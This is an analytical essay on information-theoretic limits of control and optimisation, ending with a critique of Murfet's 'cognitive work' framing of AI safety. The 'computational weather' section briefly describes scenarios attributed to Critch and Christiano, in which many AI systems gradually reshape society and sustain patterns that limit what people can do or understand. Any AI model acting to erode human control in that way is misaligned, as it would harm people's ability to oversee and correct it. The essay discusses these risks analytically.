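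A controller can also gather information without benefiting from it. Suppose the switch is already on 90% of the time and the controller obeys the same unreliable sensor. The reading now carries 0.21 bits, but the switch still ends up on 90% of the time, just as it would if the controller did nothing. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what open-loop control removes, divided by the information it gathers. The efficiency is 1 in the first two cases and 0 here.

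A better rule can sometimes recover the waste. Suppose a room's temperature typically strays from its target by one degree and the thermometer typically errs by one degree, both following a bell curve. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A heater that corrects for the full deviation shown on the thermometer wastes that half-bit, because the room is still typically off by one degree, now from the thermometer's error. If the heater corrects for only half of the deviation shown, the typical error falls to 0.71 degrees and the entropy of the temperature falls by the full half-bit.

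### Information needed to stand still

Some systems become more disordered if left alone, and a controller needs information just to prevent that. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, an equation that replaces x with r·x·(1 − x) at each step. For many values of r, the sequence of x values is chaotic, so tiny differences between starting values grow quickly. When x came near a target value, the controller could make small changes to r to keep it there.

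At one of the four targets, with r = 3.7825, a narrow range of x-values becomes about 1.5 times as wide at each step. This adds 0.59 bits of entropy, so ΔH(open) is about −0.59 bits, and a controller must gather at least 0.59 bits per step to keep x within a fixed range. Equivalently, its sensor must locate x to within about two-thirds of that range.

Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 controlled sequences for each setting. When the sensor reported which small interval x was in, the controlled range was slightly wider than the theoretical minimum at all four targets. When the sensor had random noise instead, the results were clearly worse than the minimum. The controller was using the full reading, like the heater that overcorrects. Because these simulations check a known equation, they show how closely a practical method can approach the limit but not whether the limit applies to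 nature.

### Entropy is not the goal

Touchette and Lloyd point out that their proof uses no physical principles, so the theorem applies to a suitcase or a filing system as well as to a gas. For a system in a heat bath, they multiply the entropies by kT ln 2 to get a limit on the heat a controller can extract. This limit is closely related to Sagawa and Ueda's bound on work. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* reports a similar result for physical entropy when a controller measures and acts repeatedly.

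Like Shannon's formulas, the theorem does not depend on what anyone wants. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, and they accept that it requires more than that.

The open-loop term can also be so large that the theorem sets no minimum on the information needed. A clerk who sorts a heap of letters into the right pigeonholes presumably has to read the addresses. But if burning the heap is also an option, the clerk can remove all uncertainty about where the letters are without reading anything. ΔH(open) is then at least as large as the entropy of the heap, so the theorem sets no minimum on how much the clerk must read, even though burning the letters would not sort them.

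### Wentworth's conjecture and the lock

John Wentworth conjectured a limit closer to steering, under which observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimisation. He defines a bit of optimisation differently from Yudkowsky here. In his setup, the system receives a randomly chosen goal, observes part of its environment and acts, and an outcome follows. The number of bits of optimisation is the mutual information between goal and outcome under the system's best strategy, which is how much an outsider could learn about the goal from the outcome.

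The switch fits the conjecture. A controller that cannot observe the switch and can only flip it or leave it alone produces a 50/50 result whatever its goal, so it scores zero. A controller that can observe the switch can turn it on or off as the goal requires, so it scores 1 bit.

The conjecture fails when the observation is a password. Suppose an action consists of a guess at a random 50-bit password and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message; otherwise, it is a string of zeros. Without the password, the system guesses correctly once in 2⁵⁰ tries and scores about a billionth of a bit. With the password, it scores a million bits, so observing 50 bits has added about a million bits of optimisation. Wentworth accepted this as a counterexample and guessed that one more observed bit might at most roughly double the optimisation. Doubling can't be the whole rule,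 though, because in the switch example the optimisation goes from zero bits to one.

The measures can be compared on a smaller lock with 20 random bits and two buttons. One button sets all 20 bits to zero and the other does nothing, and each is equally likely to be the working one. Someone who learns which button works has observed 1 bit, and pressing that button reduces the entropy of the 20 bits to zero. Someone who guesses gets all zeros half the time and leaves the bits random the other half. The result has an entropy of about 11 bits, with 1 bit from whether the guess worked and 10 from the half of cases in which all 20 bits stay random.

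The one observed bit therefore removes 11 more bits of entropy than a guess would have. This doesn't violate the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, though it appears to. To apply the theorem, we have to include the identity of the working button in the system, which then starts with 21 bits of entropy. An informed press removes 20 bits and leaves 1, because either button might still have been the working one. A guess removes 10 and leaves 11. If ΔH(open) were the 10 bits that a guess removes, the theorem would allow an informed press to remove only 11.

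However, ΔH(open) is the maximum over all starting distributions, including one in which the left button certainly works. From that distribution, pressing the left button without looking removes 20 bits. ΔH(open) is therefore 20 bits and the limit is 21, which the informed press does not exceed. Because the theorem's baseline includes a blind press on a lock whose working button is fixed in advance, the theorem places almost no limit on how much learning the right button can help.

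The value of the observation depends on the measure. In the table, "success" means all 20 bits are zero, and all other results count as equally bad. The row for Wentworth's measure uses a lock whose working button copies a 20-bit message chosen by the user and whose other button produces zeros. The figures are rounded, and the optimisation power scores are averages.

| Measure | Guess | Informed press | Gain |
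|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy removed from the 20 bits | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| Entropy removed from the whole lock | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Wentworth's measure | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Optimisation power, baseline of an untouched lock | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Optimisation power, baseline of a guess | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence from the result of a guess | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a million bits behind the buttons, the gains in the first four rows would grow to about half a million, and those in the last two would stay the same. Ashby's claim also holds, because the user selects one of two buttons, which is 1 bit of selection, and the other bits come from how somebody built the lock.

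### Comparing an agent with its blind double

*Do-Divergence*, a LessWrong post about Maxwell's demon, proves a limit of the kind in the table's last row. It compares an agent with an imaginary double that takes the same actions equally often but without regard to what it observes. For the demon, the double opens and shuts the door as often as the demon does, at times unrelated to the molecules. If P(agent) and P(double) are the resulting distributions of outcomes, and A and O are the agent's actions and observations, then

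D(P(agent) ‖ P(double)) ≤ I(A; O).

The proof compares the joint distributions of observations and actions for the agent and its double. These differ only in how actions depend on observations, and the KL divergence between them is the mutual information I(A; O). The outcome depends on the observation and action in the same way for both, and passing two distributions through the same process can never increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the two outcome distributions is therefore at most I(A; O).

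If the demon gets n molecules into the right half of a box, the divergence from its double's result is about n bits, so its actions must share at least n bits with its observations. The demon can watch only a tiny area around the door, because the theorem constrains the total information it uses and doesn't require it to know where all the molecules are at once.

This result needs no maximum over starting distributions, and it extends to a measure that includes goals. Garrabrant's score, in its D(q‖p) version, is a minimum over possible distributions, including the agent's actual one. If the baseline is the blind double, an agent that improves on it therefore scores at most I(A; O).

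That is probably the closest match to the limit Wentworth wanted, but it applies only to the part of an agent's effect that comes from responding to observations. A machine that turns every die to 8 without looking scores zero, however useful the 8s are, because its blind double does the same thing.

### What the key-holder already knows

Using a password also requires knowing what it opens. The LessWrong writer dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, tried to find out how much of this knowledge a lock requires. The model world is a single string of bits, and its laws are a list of reversible operations, which rules out a lock that simply overwrites its contents.

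A reversible lock is still possible. It compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. This takes three operations of a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits when a third is 1. It also uses up two prepared bits, one set to 0 and one to 1, which dr s calls fuel. Afterwards the fuel bits look random on their own, although the string as a whole has lost no information. To put 20 zeros somewhere by swapping, the lock must already have 20 zeros elsewhere, and the disordered bits they replace move to where the zeros were.

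Each operation in the list must specify which bits it acts on. In a world of a million bits, an address takes 20 bits, so the three operations, with three addresses each, take 180 bits to describe, and the lock steers only one bit. A more powerful basic operation with four addresses needs no fuel and takes 80 bits to describe for each bit steered. Steering a thousand bits then takes 80,000 bits of description, but if those bits are in consecutive positions, a loop shortens the whole description to about 90 bits.

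*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* therefore concludes that there is no fixed limit on how much optimisation a single observed bit can allow, even in a reversible world. Knowledge of the world's rules, written out in full, is always larger than the optimisation it permits, but compression can make it smaller, and dr s doubts that there is a hard theorem here. Laws of nature are useful because they are so compressible. A person who knows a few equations can use them wherever there is something to apply them to.

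An agent also gradually loses control if it doesn't know all the rules. Suppose it doesn't know 1% of the operations in the million-bit world. Each unknown operation may scramble a bit the agent cares about, and after 100 million operations, only about 37% of these bits remain as the agent intended.

One commenter would credit a two-way switch, as in the two-button case, with only 1 bit and credit the rest to whoever built it. Another considered someone who steals a leading player's account in an online game. The login details might be 40 bits long and the account's resources worth a thousand bits of optimisation, but the thief also needs to know the game. Both are reasonable ways to assign credit, but neither provides a formula, because nobody in the discussion found a way to measure the thief's knowledge of the game that doesn't depend on how the thief describes it.

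### Losing bits over a distance

People can act only indirectly on most of what they want to change. Wentworth (2022) began to study this situation in *Optimization at a Distance*, and argued in a follow-up post that bits of optimisation can only be lost on the way. He defines these bits as the KL divergence between the distribution with the optimiser at work and a reference distribution. For example, a marble might be equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. If someone tips the box so that the marble lands at random in one of the four slots on the lower side, the possibilities shrink from 16 to four, which is 2 bits of optimisation.

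Suppose the optimiser's output affects one thing, which affects another, and so on to a distant target. The theorem compares this output with a reference output, such as random noise, as both pass along the same chain. The divergence between the two stays the same or falls at every link, for the same reason as in *Do-Divergence*. A commenter on Wentworth's argument recognised this as an information-theoretic version of the second law of thermodynamics.

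This loss occurs, for example, when an operator signals a lamp through a line of relays. The operator always sends "on", and the reference is a fair coin toss, so the operator's output is 1 bit from the reference. Each relay flips the signal it receives one time in ten. After the first relay the signal is "on" 90% of the time, which is 0.53 bits from the reference. After the second it is "on" 82% of the time, which is 0.32 bits from the reference.

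The theorem allows a small output to have large effects. If the lamp starts a factory, thousands of parts end up in different places, but the divergence is still at most 1 bit, because under the reference the factory would have started half the time anyway. The theorem also doesn't limit the optimisation power of a single lucky outcome. But if the operator is certain to do at least as well as a given result, that result's optimisation power against the same reference can't exceed the number of bits in the output.

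The argument assumes that all of the optimiser's influence passes through its output, and that each link responds to what reaches it in the same way in both cases. An optimiser that observes its surroundings can break the second assumption. The controller that looks at the switch flips it half the time, as often as one that tosses a coin to decide, so its output, taken alone, has zero bits. But the switch always ends up on, which is 1 bit away from the coin-tosser's result, so a bit seems to have appeared between the output and the final state of the switch.

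The missing bit is the controller's information about the switch. If we track the observation and the output together, the chain behaves as it should again, and the limit at any distance becomes the divergence of the output from the reference plus I(A; O), where the reference output must be independent of the observation. *Do-Divergence* covers the case where the divergence is zero, and Wentworth's argument covers the case where I(A; O) is zero. The combined limit still does not depend on the goal, since an output that steers the lamp to the wrong setting has just as many bits.

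### A heat engine made of coins

None of these results includes anything like the first law of thermodynamics. They limit how far distributions can change, but they don't track a conserved quantity as it moves from one place to another. In *Generalized Heat Engine*, Wentworth looked for a more complete thermodynamics outside physics and asked what could serve as work, heat or a refrigerator. His engine uses a "hot" pool of many biased coins that each show heads with probability 0.2, and a "cold" pool where the probability is 0.1. His main idea is that an engine can move uncertainty around but cannot reduce it.

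The coins behave like an engine if every operation is reversible and the total number of heads stays the same. Heads then correspond to energy. A third pool starts with every coin showing tails, and the engine's work is the number of these coins that it turns into known heads.

Removing one head from the hot pool divides the number of possible arrangements of its coins by about four, so its entropy falls by 2 bits. Adding one head to the cold pool multiplies its number of arrangements by about nine, so its entropy rises by 3.17 bits. A known head adds no uncertainty to the third pool. If the engine takes 100 heads from the hot pool, it removes 200 bits of uncertainty, which must reappear somewhere. The cold pool must receive about 63 of the heads to gain those 200 bits, so at most about 37 can become work.

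The limit has the same form as the one for a steam engine, 1 − T(cold)/T(hot). The "temperature" of a pool is the number of heads needed to raise its entropy by one bit, which is 1/2 for the hot pool and 1/3.17 for the cold one. In this model, one pool is not enough because every known head would remove 2 bits of uncertainty from the hot pool, and there would be no second pool to absorb them.

This gives both an accounting identity and a limit on conversion, without using joules. But both depend on the rule that heads cannot be created. Turning over a known tail is reversible, so without this rule anyone could fill the third pool with heads directly and would not need the engine. No such rule constrains someone who turns a die from 1 to 8 or a switch from off to on, because the number of 8s is not conserved and no cold pool has to take the remainder.

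The coin engine therefore bounds the number of known heads, not optimisation power in general. Lorell (2024) returned to the subject in *Generalized Stat Mech* with another heat engine example, and admitted that attempts to use statistical mechanics beyond physics tend to be shallow and unsatisfying. A reader couldn't tell which moves the engine's operator was allowed to make. Physical law determines the allowed moves for a gas, but for a chess player or a company, somebody would first have to find a quantity that every allowed move leaves unchanged.

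## Cognitive work: the proposal and the objections to it

The mathematician Daniel Murfet applies the analogy to AI without first looking for a quantity that every allowed move leaves unchanged. In *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, which develops ideas from his talk at the Australian AI Safety Forum in November 2024, he compares data centres to power plants. Power plants and the machines connected to them do physical work, while data centres and the AI models they run do cognitive work, meaning directed and improbable changes in the world's information content. On this definition, a model does cognitive work whenever it answers a question or helps somebody make a decision.

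Murfet offers the idea as another vocabulary for talking about AI safety. He gives no formula, and when a reader asked for a toy model, he said he had none to share yet.

Murfet's main image is a boulder on a hillside, and he describes training a language model as the cognitive equivalent of pushing the boulder uphill. The boulder is only atoms, but its position lets it do work, or damage, when it rolls. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are likewise only bits, but weights that predict text well are extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

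Murfet then argues that exploiting a powerful natural phenomenon often requires extreme conditions. These can hurt people, so safety requires controls in proportion to how extreme the conditions are. A nuclear reactor, for example, has thick walls because human bodies cannot withstand its heat and pressure. A file of weights on a hard drive poses no such physical danger, but Murfet suggests another way harm could occur, which is that people evolved to cope with a limited range of speed and complexity in the things they have to predict. Our ancestors were exposed to only traces of lead, and lead now harms us partly because our proteins bind to it and malfunction. In the same way, our methods of predicting and controlling our surroundings may fail among large numbers of thinking machines.

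Lead is a better comparison than the reactor, because lead does harm by fitting into a protein, not through the energy it contains. But toxicologists can measure a dose of lead, while cognitive work has no agreed unit. One reader hoped that threatening human existence takes some minimum amount of cognitive work, perhaps far more than useful jobs require. A regulator could then cap cognitive work somewhere between those two amounts. The cap would work only if danger rose with the amount of work, but finding a 50-bit password counts as the same amount whether it opens an email account or the controls of a power station.

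Katja Grace, writing on the AI Impacts blog in 2026, thinks a large increase in cognitive labour would be very good by itself, and that distributing it more unequally would be bad but not fatal. She worries that most of the new labour might go to new actors whose values do not favour a long and flourishing human future. On her account, the aims of cognitive labour matter at least as much as the amount, whereas a falling boulder does the same damage whatever anyone intended.

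### One bit about chemistry

Murfet came closest to a calculation in the discussion under *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*. In the example, a person faces a chemistry question with four options, A, B, C and D, and thinks them equally likely. A model given only the four letters cannot help. If the prompt includes the question and the model has learnt chemistry, its answer may convince the person that C and D are wrong, while leaving A and B equally likely. The model has then reduced the person's uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy, from 2 bits to 1.

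Optimisation power is also 1 bit if the elimination is correct, because someone who crosses out two options at random keeps the right one half the time. But if the right answer is C, the model has led the person to rule it out, so optimisation power falls to 0 while the entropy measure still gives 1 bit of work.

A third calculation shows what has gone wrong. It divides the probability the person gives to the correct option after the answer by the probability they gave it before, then takes the base-2 logarithm. The result is positive if the person has moved towards the truth and negative if they have moved away from it.

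| What the model does | Correct option | Entropy removed (bits) | Movement towards the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out C and D | A | 1 | +1 |
| Rules out C and D | C | 1 | unlimited loss |
| Cuts C and D to 5% each, leaves A and B at 45% each | A | 0.53 | +0.85 |
| Cuts C and D to 5% each, leaves A and B at 45% each | C | 0.53 | −2.32 |
| Persuades someone 97% sure of C that it is A or B | A | −0.76 | +5.64 |

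In the last row, where the other three options start at 1% each, the model has corrected a confident mistake. Under the entropy measure, this is negative work because the person is now less certain.

The two columns agree on average only if the model is as reliable as the person believes. In the third and fourth rows, the person ends up 90% confident that the answer is A or B. If that is right nine times in ten, the average movement towards the truth is 0.53 bits, the same as the entropy removed. If it is right only half the time, which is no better than chance, the person moves 0.74 bits away from the truth on average, but the entropy removed is still 0.53 bits.

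Murfet acknowledges that a model only approximates the truth, but he argues that its biases make the work "nontrivially directed", with a systematic overall effect. For example, a model that wrongly favours one answer pushes everyone who asks towards that answer. This is consistent, since physical work does not have to be useful either: a wrecking ball does the same work whether or not it hits the right house. But "directed" now means only that the pushes are in the same direction. Although Murfet describes his perspective as similar to Yudkowsky's, Yudkowsky's measure requires a ranking of outcomes, which the drop in entropy does not use.

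### Which laws?

When a commenter asked what laws govern cognitive work, Murfet replied that they are "just information theory". Information theory does contain an accounting identity, which states that, on average, the uncertainty before an answer equals the information the answer carries plus the uncertainty that remains. It also limits conversion, because processing data never adds information about its source. An answer therefore cannot carry more information about the correct option than the model and the prompt together contain.

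If cognitive work were simply mutual information, these theorems would be its laws. But Murfet's definition also requires the change to be directed and unlikely to occur by chance, and he does not say how to include either requirement in the calculation. The limits on control and steering from the previous section also come from information theory, but each holds for its own measure, so Murfet would have to choose a measure before anyone could apply these limits to cognitive work.

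Elsewhere in the discussion he suggested that researchers might infer cognitive work indirectly from other quantities, just as the first law gives an engine's work by subtraction. He had not found a theory that did this. A reader proposed starting with the boundary of the system, using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a thing from its surroundings, so that the two influence each other only through those variables. An analyst might then treat an institution or a collection of AI systems as a single entity and study its effect on everything else. Markov blankets could show where to draw the boundary, but the analyst would still need a quantity whose totals balance across it.

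*The Thermodynamics of Attention* proposes an analogue of the first law for the training of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer, the design behind most language models, determines how much each part of a text affects its processing of the other parts. The proposal divides the energy budget of training into a heat term, the entropic cost of ordering attention, and a work term, a gain in mutual information. For a gas, experimenters can measure the change in energy, the heat and the work separately, so experiments could have contradicted the first law. The proposed division is a law in the same sense only if someone can measure the total without adding up the two terms. Such a law would also concern how a model learns, whereas Murfet's claim is about what a model's answers do to the world.

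### Evolution and copying

One of the same commenter's more specific objections was about where cognitive work comes from. An engineer can say where a power plant's energy came from. People built the AI models and evolution produced the people, so where did evolution's cognitive work come from? Another reader answered that it came from all the organisms that lived, hunted and reproduced over billions of years. On this view, natural selection is a slow, random algorithm running in parallel on a vast number of machines. Murfet first said that he did not know, and later that he was not offering evolution as an example of cognitive work.

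The proposal's definition of cognitive work seems to include evolution, since a genome that builds a working wing is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If "directed" requires a mind with a goal, evolution does not count, but then the first minds' capacity for cognitive work had no source. If selection counts as direction, evolution did a huge amount of cognitive work, and the reader's answer describes the process without naming a source. A biologist can trace a bird's energy back through its food to sunlight, but nobody has identified a stock of cognitive work that was depleted as wings evolved.

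Copying creates a similar problem. Lifting a second boulder to the top of the hill takes as much work as lifting the first, but a model's weights can be copied without training the model again. If the weights are stored cognitive work, copying the file seems to double the amount stored with almost no further work.

The reader who had answered for evolution suggested KT-complexity, which is similar to the description complexity used in algorithmic entropy but also takes account of how long the program runs. Two identical files have hardly more KT-complexity than one, because the program needs only an extra instruction to print the file again and the copy can be made quickly. Copying a file therefore does not double the stored quantity, which answers the objection as far as that quantity is concerned.

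The answer does not cover what the copies do. With enough hardware, two copies can answer twice as many questions as one, and neither loses anything by answering, whereas a boulder loses potential energy as it rolls downhill. The weights are more like the plans for an engine than its fuel. People can copy and reuse them without using them up, but each running copy still needs energy.

### Passwords and useless weights

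The commenter next objected that passwords can unlock optimisation, as the two-button lock did. A model that reminds someone of a forgotten 50-bit password removes 50 bits of uncertainty, whether the password opens an empty folder or a company's accounts.

The reader who favoured KT-complexity thought it would at least handle cryptographic keys correctly. In public-key cryptography, anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The public key determines the private one, so a short program could find the private key by trying every possibility. Ordinary description complexity doesn't count the time this search takes, so it assigns the private key almost no complexity once the public key is known. The computer scientist Leonid Levin included time by adding the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program.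 If the search takes 2¹²⁸ steps, this adds 128 bits, as much as writing out a 128-bit key in full. The result is a sensible measure of how hard the key is to get, but not of how valuable the things it gives access to are.

The last objection is directly relevant to the boulder. The commenter compared an ordinary language model's weights with those of a model trained on labels from a cryptographic random number generator. This kind of generator expands a short secret seed into a long string that no practical computation can distinguish from coin tosses.

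In a small example, two networks each learn to label a million photographs with a 0 or a 1. For the first network, 1 means that the picture contains a dog. For the second, a random generator supplies the labels. If both learn all their labels perfectly, both score a million bits, because coin tossing would match either set with a probability of 2^−1,000,000. The two sets of weights are equally improbable, but only the first is useful, because on new photographs the first network is usually right and the second is right half the time.

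Murfet compared this to building a power plant out of dark matter, which hardly interacts with ordinary matter. The energy may be there, but using it to move something requires a chain of couplings to that thing. Similarly, a model can reduce someone's uncertainty only if a chain of variables that share information connects the person's question to the model's predictions. He added that language models compress many kinds of text well, so this seems to work fairly generally.

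The reply is right, and there is a precedent in physics. A tank of hot water can drive an engine only if something colder is nearby, so its capacity for work also depends on its surroundings. But their temperature is all one needs to know about them to calculate that capacity. For a model, one would need to know which questions people will ask, what they already believe and how much they trust the answers. A model's capacity for cognitive work therefore depends on its users as well as its weights, and can't be measured by finding out how unlikely the weights are.

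The labels still count as simple under KT-complexity, despite its advocate's claim that it treats pseudorandom strings just like random ones. A short program containing the generator and the 128-bit seed prints the million labels quickly, and even if it took a billion steps, Levin's formula would add only 30 bits. But nobody can find this program from the labels alone. To distinguish the two networks, a measure would have to separate patterns that a learner can discover from patterns that it cannot, and the length of the shortest program does not do that, even with running time included.

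### Comparing a bit with a joule

The one bit of information about chemistry is the only amount of cognitive work anyone in the discussion calculated, so it is the obvious one to compare with physical work.

Cognitive work is not conserved. When a gas raises a piston, the energy comes from the gas and the water around it, but a model loses nothing when its answer gives someone one bit. If that person later forgets the answer, nobody else gains the bit.

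The bits from two unrelated questions add up, as joules do. If two models both rule out C and D on the same question, however, they remove only 1 bit between them. Two hints can also remove more uncertainty together than the sum of what each removes alone. Suppose a quiz has two yes-or-no questions. One hint is that they have the same answer, and the other is that the answer to the second is yes. Neither hint alone removes any uncertainty about the first question, but together they remove 1 bit, and whichever comes last appears to remove all of it. The total is also ambiguous when many people ask the same question. If a thousand students each learn that C and D are wrong, their individual uncertainties fall by 1,000 bits in total, but together they have learned only 1 bit about chemistry.

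The drop in a person's entropy depends only on their beliefs at the start and end, whereas physical work depends on the path between states, as it did for the expanding gas. A one-line hint gives the same drop as an hour of teaching that produces the same beliefs. If a model first persuades the person that the answer is C, entropy falls by 2 bits. If it then withdraws the claim and leaves A and B equally likely, entropy rises by 1 bit, so the net drop is 1 bit, as before. As with Altair's relative optimisation, the drop therefore behaves like a fall in free energy rather than like work.

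Joules of work have fixed exchange rates, so the same amount of electrical work can raise the same weight anywhere. Bits are also interchangeable in communication, where a line that carries a million bits a second can carry music or chemistry data at that rate. But nobody can exchange a bit of certainty about chemistry for one about the bus timetable. One reader imagined a strategy game in which players use resources either to plan further ahead or to build better castles. Such a game could show how much planning is worth a castle, but this exchange rate would hold only under that game's rules.

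The analogy works best for setting limits on what a person can learn. The answer to a question with four equally likely options can provide at most 2 bits, and a yes-or-no answer at most 1, whatever produces it. As the lock shows, these limits do not restrict how much of the world the person can rearrange afterwards.

The commenter who asked for laws guessed that cognitive work would resemble memetics, the attempt to treat ideas like genes. Memetics produced one or two useful expressions but did not become a science like genetics. The commenter hoped to be wrong, and information theory does provide more structure than memetics had. But that structure describes uncertainty, and nobody has yet shown that it also applies to directed change.

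### The claim that it is literally work

A reader supported Murfet's claim that cognitive work "is literally work" by pointing to the minimum work needed to train a model. This minimum is worth calculating.

A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits. If the memory's initial contents are unknown, Landauer's bound gives a minimum energy of 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ joules for setting every bit at a temperature of 300 kelvin, enough to lift one milligram by about half a millimetre. The same minimum applies to filling the memory with zeros.

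The zeros fit the description of stored physical work better than the trained weights do. A blank memory can act as fuel, because an ideal device could lift that milligram by letting the bits become random. A memory full of trained weights can do this only to the extent that somebody can compress them or use another copy to clear them. By the physical measure, then, writing trained weights onto a blank disk reduces the disk's capacity to do work, whereas pushing a boulder uphill stores work.

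When Murfet says that trained weights have low entropy, he seems to mean that very few possible settings of the weights would predict text as well. This is a legitimate quantity, but it is the optimisation power of training, with settings ranked by predictive accuracy, and not the thermodynamic entropy of the disk that stores the weights.

The physical minimum also does not depend on what the bits record, as the two thermostats showed. One bit in a hospital's database may record whether a patient is allergic to penicillin and another whether the patient takes sugar in tea, but the minimum is the same for both.

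Murfet suggested making the idea more concrete by imagining Maxwell's demon as a language model. The literal claim is correct for the demon because its success is an amount of energy, but the claim does not extend to a model that recommends a drug or a chess move.

### Computational weather

Murfet's predictions concern many AI systems at once. He expects a steady supply of cognitive work to create and maintain stable patterns in civilisation's "computational weather", much as sunlight sustains the Earth's weather. Just as water molecules together form a whirlpool, AI systems that each make locally sensible decisions might unintentionally maintain patterns that limit what people can do or understand, even if no single system is misaligned (has aims its developers did not want).

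The worry does not depend on thermodynamics, since such dangers could arise whether or not cognitive work is a measurable quantity. Murfet cites two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, who described related dangers in 2021. Critch wrote about self-sustaining processes that emerge from many interacting AI systems and resist change. Christiano told a story in which AI systems gradually reshape society through steps that each look beneficial.

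Murfet also thinks that society may change abruptly when the speed, density or complexity of cognitive work passes some threshold, much as water turns to steam at a critical point. He suggests that such changes could appear in markets, in recommendation systems or in the influence of human decisions. A physicist can predict the temperature at which water will boil under a given pressure. But without definitions of speed, density and complexity, almost any sudden change in society would fit Murfet's prediction, and a long period without one would not count against it.

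As early evidence, he cites *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), in which Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched millisecond-by-millisecond prices from 2006 to 2011 for many stocks on several exchanges. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They defined a spike the same way, but for rising prices. They found 18,520 such events, or about 14 per trading day. In one crash in November 2009, a stock fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, though its price was so low that it lost only 22 cents. In a spike the following year, another stock rose 26% in the same length of time.

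They then examined the distribution of these events' sizes. Over longer periods, price movements tend to follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a movement always divides its frequency by roughly the same factor. Events lasting more than a second fitted a power law well, but the fit broke down as shorter events were included, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and many human reactions take about a second. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below these durations people can no longer influence prices, and the market enters an all-machine phase. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), a peer-reviewed version, also reports an abrupt transition of this kind.

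The abrupt transition is between events of different durations, not between different dates or levels of machine trading, so it does not show that adding cognitive work pushed the market past a threshold. Some of the change in fit may also come from sample size. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000, and a statistical test detects small departures from a power law more easily with more data. Johnson and colleagues say that other statistics show the same transition, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

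Their data did not identify who made the trades, so they could not directly check whether machines caused the short events. They leave room for other explanations and say that telling them apart may require knowing who made the trades. The events also match Murfet's stable patterns poorly, because both examples above reversed quickly and only the tendency for such events to recur lasted.

Johnson and colleagues' explanation raises a deeper difficulty for the analogy. In their model, N traders, who may be people or programs, all watch the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) strategies for responding to them. If 1,000 traders remember three movements, they have only 16 strategies, so about 62 traders share each one on average. Those who share a strategy buy and sell together, which makes prices jump. If they remember 12 movements, there are 8,192 strategies and little crowding.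 Quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the typical price swing in the crowded market but only doubles it in the uncrowded one.

Johnson and colleagues place fast trading programs in the crowded market because a program that must act within a fraction of a second has to be simple and use little memory. On this account, the crashes come from many programs doing too little computation, and doing it in the same way, rather than from a high concentration of cognitive work. The suggested remedy is to add traders with different strategies. Traders with random strategies could shrink the crashes by a factor of up to about 1.4, and traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones could shrink them by a factor of about ten. Either group would add computation to the market.

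## Measuring how far a language model departs from a baseline

Changes in a language model are easier to measure than the effect of trading programs on the market. Nobody can say how many bits those programs moved the market, because nobody knows how often share prices would have crashed without them. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Engineers usually make a chatbot by modifying an earlier "base" model, which still exists afterwards and can provide the baseline distribution. They can give the base model the same prompt ten thousand times and compare its answers with the modified model's.

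A measure of steering needs a ranking of answers as well as their probabilities, because an improbable answer isn't necessarily a good one. By an estimate discussed below, English prose carries about 0.77 bits per character, so a typical passage of 100 characters has a surprisal of about 77 bits, whether it is brilliant or dull. The jumbled coin flips had the same problem. For language models, the ranking usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a numerical score.

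### The best of sixteen drafts

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to one prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 16 and the scores are continuous, so no two answers tie. An analyst could measure this selection as 4, 2.65 or 4.88 bits.

The 4 bits are log₂ 16, the number of drafts on a logarithmic scale. For the other two figures, let v be the share of the base model's answers that score worse than the one kept. A single draft is equally likely to have any v between 0 and 1. For the best of 16, v has probability density 16v¹⁵, the Beta distribution used earlier to estimate a number of blind tries. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this density:

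D = ln n − (n − 1)/n = ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

Optimisation power, Yudkowsky's measure, is the surprisal of drawing an answer at least as good from the base model. Its average is the average of −ln(1 − v), which equals the harmonic number

H₁₆ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 = 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits.

| Drafts | log₂ n | KL divergence (bits) | Average optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
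| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

The number of drafts measures effort, the KL divergence measures how much the distribution of answers has changed, and optimisation power measures how high the chosen answer ranks. A model that always gave a random answer from the top sixteenth would have a KL divergence of exactly 4 bits from the base model. Choosing the best of 16 drafts changes the distribution less, because the best draft falls in the top sixteenth only 64% of the time. Optimisation power is above 4 bits partly because a single draft, with no selection, already averages 1.44 bits. Subtracting that leaves 3.43 bits due to selection.

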